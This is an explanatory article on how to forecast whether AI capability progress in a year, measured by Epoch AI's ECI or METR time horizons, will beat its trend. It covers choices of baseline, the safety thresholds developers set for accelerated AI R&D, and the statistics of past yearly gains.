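# Forecasting the probability of above-trend AI capability progress in a given year

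## What a forecast of above-trend progress says

A forecast of above-trend AI progress gives the probability that AI will improve by clearly more over a stated period, usually a calendar year, than its recent pace implies. A few research organisations publish regular measurements of what AI models (trained systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5) can do, and forecasters, developers and officials argue about how those measurements will change. The pace has changed before. Epoch AI, one of these organisations, estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capability index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted roughly half the progress that followed.

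### Four choices

"AI will speed up next year" is too vague to forecast, because two people could disagree afterward about whether it had happened. To make it checkable, a forecaster has to choose a measure of progress, a baseline (the past rate to compare the year with), a multiple of that baseline for the year to reach, and a period. For example, a forecaster could give a probability that the frontier ECI score will rise by at least 22.5 points in 2027, which is 1.5 times the recent rate of 15 points a year. Anyone could then look up in January 2028 whether it did.

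Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score per model. The frontier is the best score reached by any model released up to a given date, so it rises in steps, each time a new model breaks the record. A point on the scale has no natural meaning, so it is easier to interpret a rise by comparing it with the gap between two models. On Epoch AI's published list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A rise of 22.5 points in 2027 would exceed the 20-point gap between these two models, which were released nearly fourteen months apart.

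Changing any of the four choices can change the verdict on the same year. A 15-point year is exactly on trend against the recent baseline and almost double the trend against the pace before April 2024. The multiple matters as much. The frontier ended 2025 at about 155, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. That makes some 19 points with seven weeks of the year to go, or nearly 1.3 times 15. By then 2026 had already beaten its trend at a multiple of 1.2, and it had not at 1.5. (The subtraction is rough. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as results come in, and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a change in the statistics behind them.)

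The other measure forecasters often use is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Because horizons grow exponentially, people usually describe their growth by its doubling time. *METR Time Horizons* converts METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling to about 3.3-fold growth a year. Twice that pace means twice as many doublings a year, or one every three and a half months. That is about 11-fold annual growth, not the 6.6-fold that doubling the 3.3 figure would give. The ECI needs no such conversion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found that a model's score closely tracks the logarithm of its time horizon, so a steady number of points a year corresponds to a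 steady doubling time.

A forecast of above-trend progress covers only the measure the forecaster picks, and progress in the same year can be above trend on one accurate measure but not on another. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and that the length of task AI handles inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd looks instead at the revenue of the leading companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in the part of 2026 he had data for.

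### What drives the scores

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model. Developers use it in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous amount of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, were the first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI notes that the faster pace of progress since 2024 roughly coincides with the rise of these models.

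Developers also improve algorithmic efficiency, which means they need less training compute to reach a fixed level of capability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that this requirement falls about sixfold a year, though their range is very wide. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a later model uses twice the compute of an earlier one, and its algorithms could match the earlier model with half the compute, effective compute has grown fourfold.

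A forecast can use effective compute as its measure of progress. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in a pilot survey of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments but mostly don't specialise in AI. Participants estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be three times the baseline pace. The specialists' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

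Neither number applies directly to the ECI sentence about 2027. The survey's multiple is twice as high, which makes the event less likely, but the two years could begin at any time before 2027, which makes it more likely. METR also saw signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently despite careful drafting, and with 18 people the medians are suggestive at best.

Automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, is a different kind of driver from compute and algorithms. Extra chips only improve the model they are used for, but a model that speeds up research helps build its successor, which may speed up research further. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* calls this process recursive self-improvement. Much of the interest in above-trend years comes from the possibility that this feedback loop has become fast enough to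 have a visible effect on the scores.

### A jump is not a trend break

A year can beat its trend because one model lands far above its predecessors, after which later models improve at the old rate. That is a single jump. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate itself. Suppose again that the baseline is 15 points a year and that 2027 needs 22.5:

| What happens | Gain in 2027 | Gain in 2028 | Does 2027 reach 22.5? |
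| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stays at 15 a year | 15 | 15 | No |
| One model adds a jump of 10 points on top of the usual 15 | 25 | 15 | Yes |
| The rate rises to 25 a year on 1 January 2027 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| The rate doubles to 30 a year on 1 October 2027 | 18.75 | 30 | No |

The jump and the January break give the same total for 2027 and differ only in the following year. In the October break, the pace doubles but the forecast still resolves as "no", because nine months of the year ran at the old rate. To count, a doubling has to start by 1 July if the multiple is 1.5, or on 1 January if it is 2.

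The 2024 change was a trend break by this definition. Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the date when the frontier's slope changed, and it picked April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times what it had been. When they tested the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

A similar dispute ran through 2026. In November METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. On the company's own version of the ECI, its models' scores had been growing since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the publicly available models alone could show a single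 jump at Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, with the same growth rate before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't easily check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. The estimate also covers only Anthropic, and the frontier, which depends on other companies' models too, may not have sped up as much.

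Fast progress differs from accelerating progress. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it might go from one hour to two in one spring and from eight hours to sixteen in the next. The second gain is eight times larger in hours, so someone who tracks hours will report an acceleration every year, even though the doubling time has not changed.

For the same reason, a steep trend is little evidence that a given year will beat it. On Epoch AI's list, the frontier rose by 12.4 points over calendar 2025 and by 15.0 over the twelve months to the end of June 2026. Both gains are large, since even the smaller one is more than half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but neither is close to 22.5. The forecast depends on how far individual years stray from the trend line. If every year brought between 12 and 18 points, the trend would be just as steep, but a 22.5-point year would be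 close to impossible. The frontier had risen 19 points in 2026 by November, which suggests that the real spread is wider than that but doesn't make 22.5 a normal result.

### Rates and arrival dates

Most public argument about the future of AI is about dates, especially when a system will match people at most intellectual work, which many call artificial general intelligence (AGI). That date depends on both the rate of progress and the distance left to cover. Suppose one forecaster thinks AGI is 45 ECI points away and another thinks it is 150 points away. At 15 points a year, they expect it in three years and ten years respectively. Both could give the same probability of a 22.5-point gain in 2027. If that happened and progress then returned to 15 points a year, each would expect AGI six months earlier than before, and their dates would still be seven years apart.

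A short timeline therefore doesn't require an above-trend year. The first forecaster expects AGI in three years with progress staying on trend. An above-trend year also doesn't prove that AGI is close, because no score on the index is defined as AGI.

### Who needs the number

AI developers have the most direct use for a forecast of above-trend progress. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all include thresholds that depend on how fast AI is progressing compared with some earlier rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares these thresholds. A company that crosses its threshold is committed to stronger safeguards, which take time to build, so it has reason to estimate the chance of crossing well in advance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible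 that the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 were already past the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Governments plan budgets, staff and rules about a year ahead, and a plan that suits 15 points of progress may not suit 25. Anterola and colleagues point out that when models improve faster, defences have less time to catch up with the threats newer models create. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks grow, and that policy makers struggle to gauge it because most of the research happens inside AI companies.

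Long-range forecasts usually start from the current rate of progress. Ho and colleagues, writing in late 2025, extended their trend line by three years and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from under 3 weeks to 30. One unusually fast year near the start of such a line shifts everything after it, and if that year is a trend break, the slope changes too. Long-range forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether a fast year is a trend break. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to AGI based on the rate at the start of 2026, but it also predicts that the rate will drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can no longer grow so quickly.

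Ho and colleagues name two things that could change the trend they describe: slower growth in training compute, and AI systems that speed up algorithmic progress. A one-year forecaster has to weigh the same forces, and doing so in a set order helps avoid double counting. The forecaster starts with how often progress over a twelve-month period has been well above that of the preceding years. The forecaster then adjusts that probability for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, but only to the extent that they are growing faster or slower than in the baseline years, because the baseline already includes their usual growth. Feedback from automated AI R&D may raise the probability. The last step is to account for the chance that a developer pauses training or decides not to release a finished model, since either would leave the year's frontier score unchanged, however much its researchers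 have achieved.

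## Measuring a year's progress and choosing the baseline

To work out how often AI progress beats its trend, a forecaster needs a number for each year's progress and a number for the trend. Epoch AI and METR estimate their scores by fitting curves to test results, and the forecaster has to choose which past years to compare with. That choice alone can determine the forecast. If METR's time horizon doubles every 120 days in a given year, progress that year is 1.7 times as fast as one of METR's trend lines but a quarter slower than another.

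### How the ECI turns test results into one score

No single benchmark covers the whole range of models. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so it can't show that GPT-2 is better. An easy test can't separate two strong models either, because both get nearly everything right. The ECI addresses this by jointly estimating how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is.

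Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. With a slope of 2, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model two units above it scores 98%. The second unit adds only ten percentage points, so a nearly solved benchmark gives little information about the best models.

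In the December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three or fewer scores. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and the formula can estimate the rest. The fitting procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. It uses no release dates or compute figures, so the fairly straight line that frontier capabilities trace over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

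The test results can't fix the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. The paper therefore sets WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. Epoch AI used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 as the two fixed points for the public index, according to its *FAQ*. These models are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 index points. The paper's overall frontier trend of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 index points a year. This is below the recent 15 because the trend line also covers the slower period before April 2024.

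To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues dropped some at random and repeated the fit, 100 times over. The median frontier trend hardly moved, at 0.54 units a year, but 95% of the trends fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Anterola and colleagues cite this test as evidence that the trend is rather robust to the choice of benchmarks. It is robust enough for detecting the fivefold speed-up they are looking for, but less so for a forecast that defines above-trend as 1.5 times the baseline, because 0.64 is about 1.5 times 0.43. Someone who measured the baseline with one set of benchmarks and the year with another could find an above-trend year only because the benchmarks had changed. Using one set for both should remove much of this error.

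The set has grown since the paper. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and puts the number of scored models at 264. Epoch AI keeps each model's best result on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort. It also corrects scores for lucky guesses and faulty questions. The original FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its problems outside the hardest tier, so a raw score of 57% on those problems counts as 100%, and 40% counts as about 70%. If a model has taken both the original test and the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only the result from the corrected version in the fit.

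A single score also averages skills that can change independently. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and 170 in mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 overall. On software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. A forecast about software would therefore have had a different leading model from one about the overall index, and the two could easily have resolved differently.

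High scores don't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Anterola and colleagues partly answer this kind of objection by arguing that a measure of speed can capture how fast capabilities change even if it gets their level wrong. That works if the skills that benchmarks miss improve about as fast as the skills they cover. Hong's test can't show whether they do, because it covers only one point in time.

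### How METR derives a time horizon

METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human completion time. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. The curve is the same sigmoid as in the ECI, with task length in place of benchmark difficulty.

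The steepness of that curve depends on the tasks and strongly affects the doubling time. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) fitted the same type of curve to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience in each job judged whether a manager would accept the model's output without edits. Success fell only slowly with task length, but the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, or grew about 22-fold in a year.

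These two results are connected. The curve uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. In Mertens and colleagues' main estimate, making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds by 0.27, so doubling its length lowers them by only 0.08, or about two percentage points at a success rate near 60%. A model that gains about two percentage points at every length has therefore doubled its horizon. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from roughly 60% to 70%. That is a gain of 0.44 in log-odds, or between five and six doublings in fifteen months, which agrees with the reported doubling time of 2.7 months.

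If success on the occupational tasks had fallen twice as steeply with task length, the same ten-point improvement would have amounted to half as many doublings. Success falls much more steeply on METR's tasks, so a 2.7-month doubling time on occupational tasks doesn't show that AI progress has sped up compared with METR's trend. The year's progress and the baseline have to be measured on the same tasks.

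It's possible to translate roughly between the ECI and METR's measure. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. At that exchange rate, 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every 122 days. Ho and colleagues give a formula in which the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69 × capability). Their trend of 0.55 units a year then makes the horizon 7.6 times as long each year, a doubling every four months or so. (Their main text has "around 5 months", but the calculation in their own footnote comes to about 4.)

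METR's time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI uses to calculate the ECI, so a very fast year on METR's measure will also raise the ECI a little. Agreement between the two measures is therefore weaker evidence of an acceleration than it would be if they were independent.

### Which trend to beat

A doubling time of *d* days multiplies the horizon by 2^(365/*d*) in a year. To compare the speed of two periods, divide the baseline's doubling time by the year's. Suppose the coming year turns out to have a doubling time of 120 days, so that the horizon grows 8.2-fold. METR has published several trend lines, which differ in the period they cover:

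| METR's trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Speed of a 120-day year against this trend | Doubling time that beats it 1.5-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 1.7 times | 138 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.1 times | 87 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 0.74 times | 59 days |

Forecasters who agree on what the models did can still classify the year differently. One who uses the long-run trend and a multiple of 1.5 would call it above-trend, one who uses the trend since 2023 would call it roughly normal, and one who uses the trend since 2024 would call it a slowdown.

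The last column shows how much harder the threshold is to meet with a recent baseline. To beat the trend since 2024 by a multiple of 1.5, the horizon would have to double every 59 days, or grow about 71-fold in a year. At that rate, a four-hour horizon in January would grow to about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, by the following January.

A long period contains more models, so random differences between them affect the slope less. But it can also mix eras in which developers trained models in different ways, and the average slope may not match any of them. A short period avoids this but contains few models, so one strong release near its end can steepen the whole line. The 89-day trend is the most relevant of the three to a question about the next year, but it is probably also the least certain because it covers the shortest period.

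### Fixed and rolling baselines

A forecaster who asks the same question every year also has to choose between a fixed and a rolling baseline. A fixed baseline stays at one past period, such as 2024, while a rolling baseline moves forward with each forecast to cover the most recent year or years.

A rolling baseline can hide a steady acceleration. Suppose progress starts at 10 points a year and speeds up by 20% annually:

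| Year | Points gained | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | – | 1.0 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 1.2 | 2.07 |

By year 5, progress is twice as fast as at the start, yet in no year has it been at least 1.5 times as fast as in the year before. That would remain true even if the pattern continued for decades. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues want safety thresholds to use a fixed baseline period.

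Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a real example of the same effect. On the company's own version of the ECI, its best score rose 7 points in the 73 days from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, or 35 points a year, and then 9 points in the 61 days from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, or 54 points a year. The Mythos step was 1.5 times as fast as the step before it, but 3.3 times as fast as Anthropic's pace between early 2024 and early 2025.

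Fixed baselines have the opposite problem. After a single trend break, every later year counts as above trend. A 15-point year in 2030 would count as nearly double the pace before April 2024, even if that were ordinary by then. A recent baseline is better for forecasting whether next year will be unusual. A safety team concerned with how far progress has outpaced its defences should keep the old one, because a gradual acceleration can outpace them just as a sudden one can.

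### The speeds that developers have written into policy

The thresholds in the three developers' safety policies differ in speed, baseline and duration. Anterola and colleagues derived a common threshold from their wording:

| Who set it | Speed | Compared with | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (version of April 2026) | Twice the baseline | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research | One year, in Anthropic's explanation |
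| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times the baseline | Progress in 2024 | "several months" |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "substantially accelerating" | "historical rates" | Not stated |
| Anterola and colleagues (July 2026) | At least five times the baseline | A fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone | At least three months |

Anthropic explains its doubling with an example in effective compute. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means two such years of progress in one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic also warns that doubling the rate of progress isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input to research doesn't necessarily give twice the progress.

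Anthropic's policy also requires that the automation of research or engineering plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to a larger staff or more compute. Its baseline is hypothetical, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. Suppose compute growth slows, so that progress without AI assistance would fall from 15 ECI points a year to 8, but AI assistance keeps it at 16. The rate has doubled by Anthropic's definition, but the year looks ordinary on a chart of the ECI. Conversely, a huge investment in chips could produce a 30-point year in which automated research played little part. The probability of an above-trend year is therefore different from the probability that Anthropic crosses its threshold.

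OpenAI's wording is easier to check against a calendar. It describes an improvement of one model generation, such as the step from its reasoning model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The policy gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks for a normal generation. The faster pace also has to be sustainable for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a company has used a model to speed up AI development and progress has accelerated substantially as a result. It doesn't specify how much acceleration is substantial, so it could fit a wide range of speeds.

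Progress at twice the baseline rate for a year produces the same extra progress as five times the baseline rate for three months, as Anterola and colleagues show in an appendix. Extra progress is the amount beyond what the baseline would have delivered in the same time, so it equals (multiple − 1) × baseline rate × duration. For Anthropic this is (2 − 1) × 12 months, and for OpenAI it is (5 − 1) × 3 months, both of which equal twelve months of normal progress.

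The result also holds if capability grows exponentially. Let *r* be the baseline growth rate per year. After a year at twice that rate, capability is e^(2*r*)/e^*r* = e^*r* times its baseline level. After *m* months at five times the baseline rate, it is e^(4*rm*/12) = e^(*rm*/3) times its baseline level. The two are equal when *m* is 3.

The appendix assumes that "several months" means three. If OpenAI meant six, its threshold would require 24 months of extra progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. The appendix also assumes that AI improved as fast in 2024 as it did on average over 2018–2024, the baseline period in earlier versions of Anthropic's policy. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times as fast as that average, three months at OpenAI's speed would bring 18 months of extra progress, measured at the average pace. This second assumption looks doubtful, since Ho and colleagues date a near-doubling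 of the pace to April 2024.

The thresholds aren't interchangeable even when the extra progress is equal. A company that doubles its rate of progress for a year satisfies the speed condition in Anthropic's policy but never comes near five times the baseline. Anterola and colleagues chose the higher speed because they want a minimum that all three companies have in effect already accepted, which has to be the threshold a company crosses last.

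For a one-year forecast, a quarter of progress at five times the baseline rate is an extreme event. At a baseline of 15 ECI points a year, it would add almost 19 points in three months, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. One such quarter followed by nine months at the baseline rate would make the year's progress twice the baseline. But a year can also reach 1.5 or 2 times the baseline without any quarter that fast, so the absence of one is weak evidence about whether the year was above trend.

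### Did Claude Mythos Preview cross the line?

Anterola and colleagues tried their threshold on Mythos. Their method takes the score of a company's newest record-setting model, subtracts the score of an earlier record-setter from the same company, and divides by the time between the two releases. The earlier model is the most recent record-setter released at least three months before the newest one.

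Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos gives the model a score of 161. Opus 4.6 had 152, but it came out only 61 days earlier. The comparison therefore goes back to Opus 4.5, which had 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

For the baseline they use the step from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 357 days apart:

(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

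The ratio of the two rates is 2.66. If we ignore the three-month rule and measure from Opus 4.6, the rate is 53.9 points a year and the ratio is 3.29. Both ratios are well below 5. To reach 5, Mythos would have needed a score of 175, which is 30 points above Opus 4.5.

The scores were read off a chart, so each could be slightly wrong. An error of one point in the gain since Opus 4.5 would move the ratio to about 2.5 or 2.8, and Mythos would still be below the threshold. The baseline matters far more. The year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet began in March 2024, just before the industry's pace nearly doubled. If Anthropic's earlier progress was slower by the same factor of 1.95 that Ho and colleagues found for the frontier, a baseline from before that change would be about 8.4 points a year. The ratio would then be 5.2, and Mythos would have crossed the threshold. This is a rough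 inference, since the factor comes from a different index and from all companies together. But the proposal allows a baseline that reaches back to 2018, and one dominated by the slower years could put Mythos over the threshold.

These numbers don't belong on the same chart as the public ECI. Anthropic calculates its index with its own selection of benchmarks, and it warns that the scores are "not directly comparable to public ECI scores". The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic's baseline of 16.4 is close to the public index's 15, and its score of 161 for Mythos would fit in a list of public scores. Dividing a rate on one index by a baseline from the other would produce a meaningless multiple.

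The threshold also concerns a single company, whose pace can differ widely from the frontier's. A company that starts 15 points behind the leaders and catches up within six months has improved at 30 points a year plus the leaders' own rate of improvement. But if it only draws level, it hasn't moved the frontier.

The calculation doesn't explain why Mythos improved so much. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether benchmarks of AI research skills also sped up, and whether compute had its own trend break that could explain the gain. They argue that a large acceleration deserves extra safeguards whatever its cause, because other dangers grow faster too. They also point out that the method measures only past progress. Mythos couldn't have contributed to the research that produced it, so a high ratio at its release comes before any acceleration it might cause.

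### Ceilings, revisions and release dates

Anterola and colleagues preferred the ECI for their threshold partly because, as of May 2026, METR's suite contained only a few tasks that the best models couldn't complete. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model completes almost everything, its results on a handful of very long tasks largely determine the estimate. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

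In June 2026 METR published three readings of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and did not consider them robust. At 120 days per doubling, a factor-of-two difference between readings equals a third of a year's progress. Anyone who bases a question about 2027 on METR's measure should state in advance which reading counts and how the question resolves if METR publishes only a lower bound. Otherwise, the question could be impossible to resolve after a very fast year because the models had become too capable for the test to measure.

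The ECI has no maximum score and remains usable as long as some of its benchmarks are unsolved. However, Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve. Later results can correct those estimates, which is one reason the published scores of older models change.

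These revisions are small compared with a fivefold acceleration, but not compared with the margins in a one-year forecast. If a new fit raised recent models' scores by 3 points, subtracting last year's published score from this year's would overstate progress by a fifth of a normal year's gain. Forecasters can avoid this error by taking the opening and closing scores from the same edition of the index.

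Developers' attention to particular tests could also distort the scores. Ho and colleagues compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks that major developers report with those estimated from benchmarks they don't. The reported benchmarks gave scores 0.12 units higher (about 3 index points), a difference small enough to be chance. A constant bias would raise the scores without changing their rate of growth. The bias would create a false above-trend year only if developers began to favour the tests more heavily during that year.

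Changes in the test harness (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts) and in the amount of computing a model may use while answering are harder to dismiss. Anterola and colleagues distinguish two cases for harnesses. If better harnesses mainly help new models, a test with an old harness understates those models' capabilities, and the true acceleration is at least as large as the measured one. If better harnesses also help old models, the baseline needs to be recalculated with the new harness, because comparing new models on a good harness with old models on a poor one exaggerates the year's progress.

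Release dates add another error, since a company can use a model internally for weeks or months before the public sees it. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but outsiders often know only the release date. The delay distorts the interval between two models only if it differs between them, because a constant delay shifts both ends equally. For example, if Anthropic had Mythos a month before announcing it but released Opus 4.5 without delay, the interval would shrink from 134 days to 104 and the ratio would rise from 2.66 to 3.4. A company could also hold back a model to avoid crossing a threshold, so Anterola and colleagues think outside audits may be necessary.

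The result also depends on the day a forecaster stops measuring. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* dates the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November 2026. By then the frontier had gained about 19 points in 313 days, an annual rate of 22 points, or nearly 1.5 times the baseline of 15. If no stronger model follows before the end of December, the multiple for the calendar year will stay just under 1.3. The annual rate is higher because it is measured up to the day of a record and leaves out the wait for the next one.

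METR was among the outside organisations that tested Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A METR time horizon for the model would provide a second measure of the year's progress, but only if METR's suite has enough long tasks to measure the model. For now, the ECI is the more practical basis for a question about 2027.

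## What past variation implies

A forecaster can use past gains on the index to set a starting probability before looking at chips, algorithms or pauses. The calculation is short, but it depends on how much yearly gains vary around the trend and how often the trend changes, and nobody knows either quantity well.

### Five calendar years

The gain in a calendar year is the best score on 31 December minus the best score a year earlier. Epoch AI's list of record-holders, as it stood on 1 September 2026, covers 2024 and 2025. For an earlier analysis, Epoch AI refitted the index to include older models going back to December 2021, which adds 2022 and 2023.

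| Year | Record at the start | Record at the end | Gain | Multiple of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | GLaM, 109.0 | GPT-3.5, 118.6 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5, 118.6 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | GPT-4, 126.2 | o1, 142.7 | 16.5 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | o1, 142.7 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 12.4 | 0.8 |
| 2026, to 9 November | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 19 | 1.3 |

No year has reached 22.5 points. For 2026 to reach it, a model would have to score about 177.6 before the end of December. Developers are still releasing models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates OpenAI's newest release to 17 November, eight days after Fable 5.2.

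GPT-4 has two scores in the table because the two editions of the index differ. The gain for 2024 is 16.5 in both, but the gain for 2025 is 11.7 in the older edition and 12.4 in the newer one. The newer edition lowered Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro from 154.0 to 153.1 and added GPT-5.2 Pro, which became the year's last record. The oldest scores are much less certain. Epoch AI's interval for GLaM, a Google model from 2021, runs from 89 to 116, so the gain for 2022 is little more than a guess. The figure for 2026 has a different weakness, since it is a score published in November minus one from the September edition.

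Release dates also move points between years. If OpenAI had released o1 on 2 January 2025 instead of 17 December 2024, the gain would have been about 10 points in 2024 and about 18 in 2025, and 2025 would look like the fast year. The measured pace can also change a lot within a few weeks. On 1 September 2026 the frontier had risen only 7.4 points since the start of the year, an annual rate of 11. By 9 November it had risen 19 points.

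Epoch AI's September list can be used to measure gains over 30 twelve-month periods, one ending on the last day of each month from March 2024 to August 2026. The smallest gain is 0.3 points, because no model beat GPT-4 for almost a year after it came out. The largest is 20.0 points, in the year to the end of August 2025, so none reaches 22.5.

In the twelve months to 9 November 2026, the record rose by almost 24 points, from GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 to Fable 5.2's 174. The starting score is fairly secure, since Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-5 Pro scores almost the same in both editions. But Gemini 3 Pro had raised the record to 153.1 by 18 November 2025, so if no model has beaten Fable 5.2 since, the gain over the twelve months to 18 November 2026 is about 21 points. In that case, a question with a threshold of 22.5 points would have resolved "yes" on 9 November and "no" nine days later.

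### How little five years can establish

If the true chance of a 22.5-point gain were one in three each year, three years in a row would pass without one 30% of the time. The absence of such a gain in 2024, 2025 and 2026 so far therefore rules out very little.

The threshold of 22.5 also comes from the current baseline. Measured against the average of the previous two years instead, 2024 was at 1.96 times the baseline, 2025 at 1.05 times and 2026 so far at 1.3 times. Only one of the three years, 2024, reached 1.5 times its baseline. With one success in three tries, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying chance runs from under 1% to 91%.

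The spread of yearly gains is just as hard to estimate. The standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their average, is 3.3 points for the gains of 2024, 2025 and 2026 so far. If yearly gains follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.7 to 21 points. A year with a 22.5-point gain would almost never happen if the true value were 1.7, but would be common if it were 21.

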